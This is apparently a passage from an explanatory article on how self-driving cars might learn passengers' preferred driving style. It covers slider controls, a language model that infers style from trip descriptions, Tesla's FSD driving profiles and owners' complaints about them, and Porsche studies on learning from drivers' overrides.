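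A slider is quick to use and needs no questions, because the passenger searches for the right setting. But one number can't express every taste. Driving fast and driving close to other cars both count as aggressive, so someone who wants to go fast and keep a long gap can't find a suitable position. Liu and colleagues also report that the same position can seem aggressive in one situation and timid in another, so a passenger might have to keep adjusting it. They tested STAGE only in a simulator because they considered aggressive driving in real vehicles too risky.

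A car could also infer a passenger's preferences from what they say and how they seem. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used questionnaires and interviews in which 226 adults described trips, including their mood, their reason for travelling and how they wanted to be driven. From such descriptions, a language model chose the right driving style (aggressive, standard or conservative) 85 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent before training. The planner then applies the style within its existing safety constraints. The participants described journeys rather than taking them, but the model's guess could serve as a starting belief about the passenger's preferences. The car could then ask fewer questions, for example if the passenger has said they are late for a flight.

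### What cars on the road offer

Wang and colleagues write that existing systems typically offer a few preset modes, such as sport, comfort and eco, or settings that users adjust by hand. In 2025, for example, Tesla replaced the driver's own top-speed setting in FSD, its driver assistance system, with five profiles that range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (August 2026). Each profile sets both the speed and how readily the car overtakes and changes lanes.

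Many owners objected because they wanted to choose the speed separately from the style. They also complained that the profiles changed with software updates. Some found "Standard" too fast, and others found that "Mad Max" sometimes drove below the speed limit. The driver remains responsible for any speeding fine. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, still ruled out bringing the old setting back. In December, *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换* (王工拆车, 2026), a short video post about FSD in China, described five styles and a scroll wheel for adjusting the top speed. Tesla may have changed its mind, or may offer different controls in different countries.

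Tesla also plans to learn from its drivers. *马斯克确认：特斯拉车辆可记住 FSD 个性化驾驶偏好！* (资讯动态, 2026), a Chinese blog post from July, quotes Elon Musk as confirming that the cars will start to remember an owner's interventions and match their personal style. No owner had yet reported seeing this in the latest update. Learning from interventions is closer to what Porsche's researchers did than to asking questions. None of these reports mentions a car that asks its driver to compare two drives.

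In the Porsche research, Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people drove with a production speed-control system in everyday traffic and noted why they had overridden it. The most common reason was personal preference on open road, and people who overrode it for this reason more often were less satisfied with the system. But they didn't override it consistently in similar places. For example, a driver might regularly correct the car's speed in a few curves on their commute and leave it alone in similar ones.

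This is a problem for any method that learns a single set of weights, because it would choose the same speed for two curves with the same features. The drivers may have been responding to something the features leave out, such as a poor view round the bend. A car could ask about a particular curve, but the answer might not apply anywhere else.

Asking a question makes it obvious that the car is learning, and about what. A later simulator study by Schwager and colleagues suggests that this is an advantage. Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the speeds that the car had learned from their interventions, but only 34 rated the adaptive system higher overall. Drivers most often complained that the car didn't explain what it was doing, and several gave this as their main reason for rating the ordinary version higher. The car also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating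 to undo.

No published study seems to have tested a car that chooses preference questions and asks its passenger during the ride. Researchers therefore don't yet know whether people's choices between clips predict which ride they prefer once they can feel it. They could find out with existing technology by having people choose between two clips of a merge, then driving them through both on a closed track in random order.
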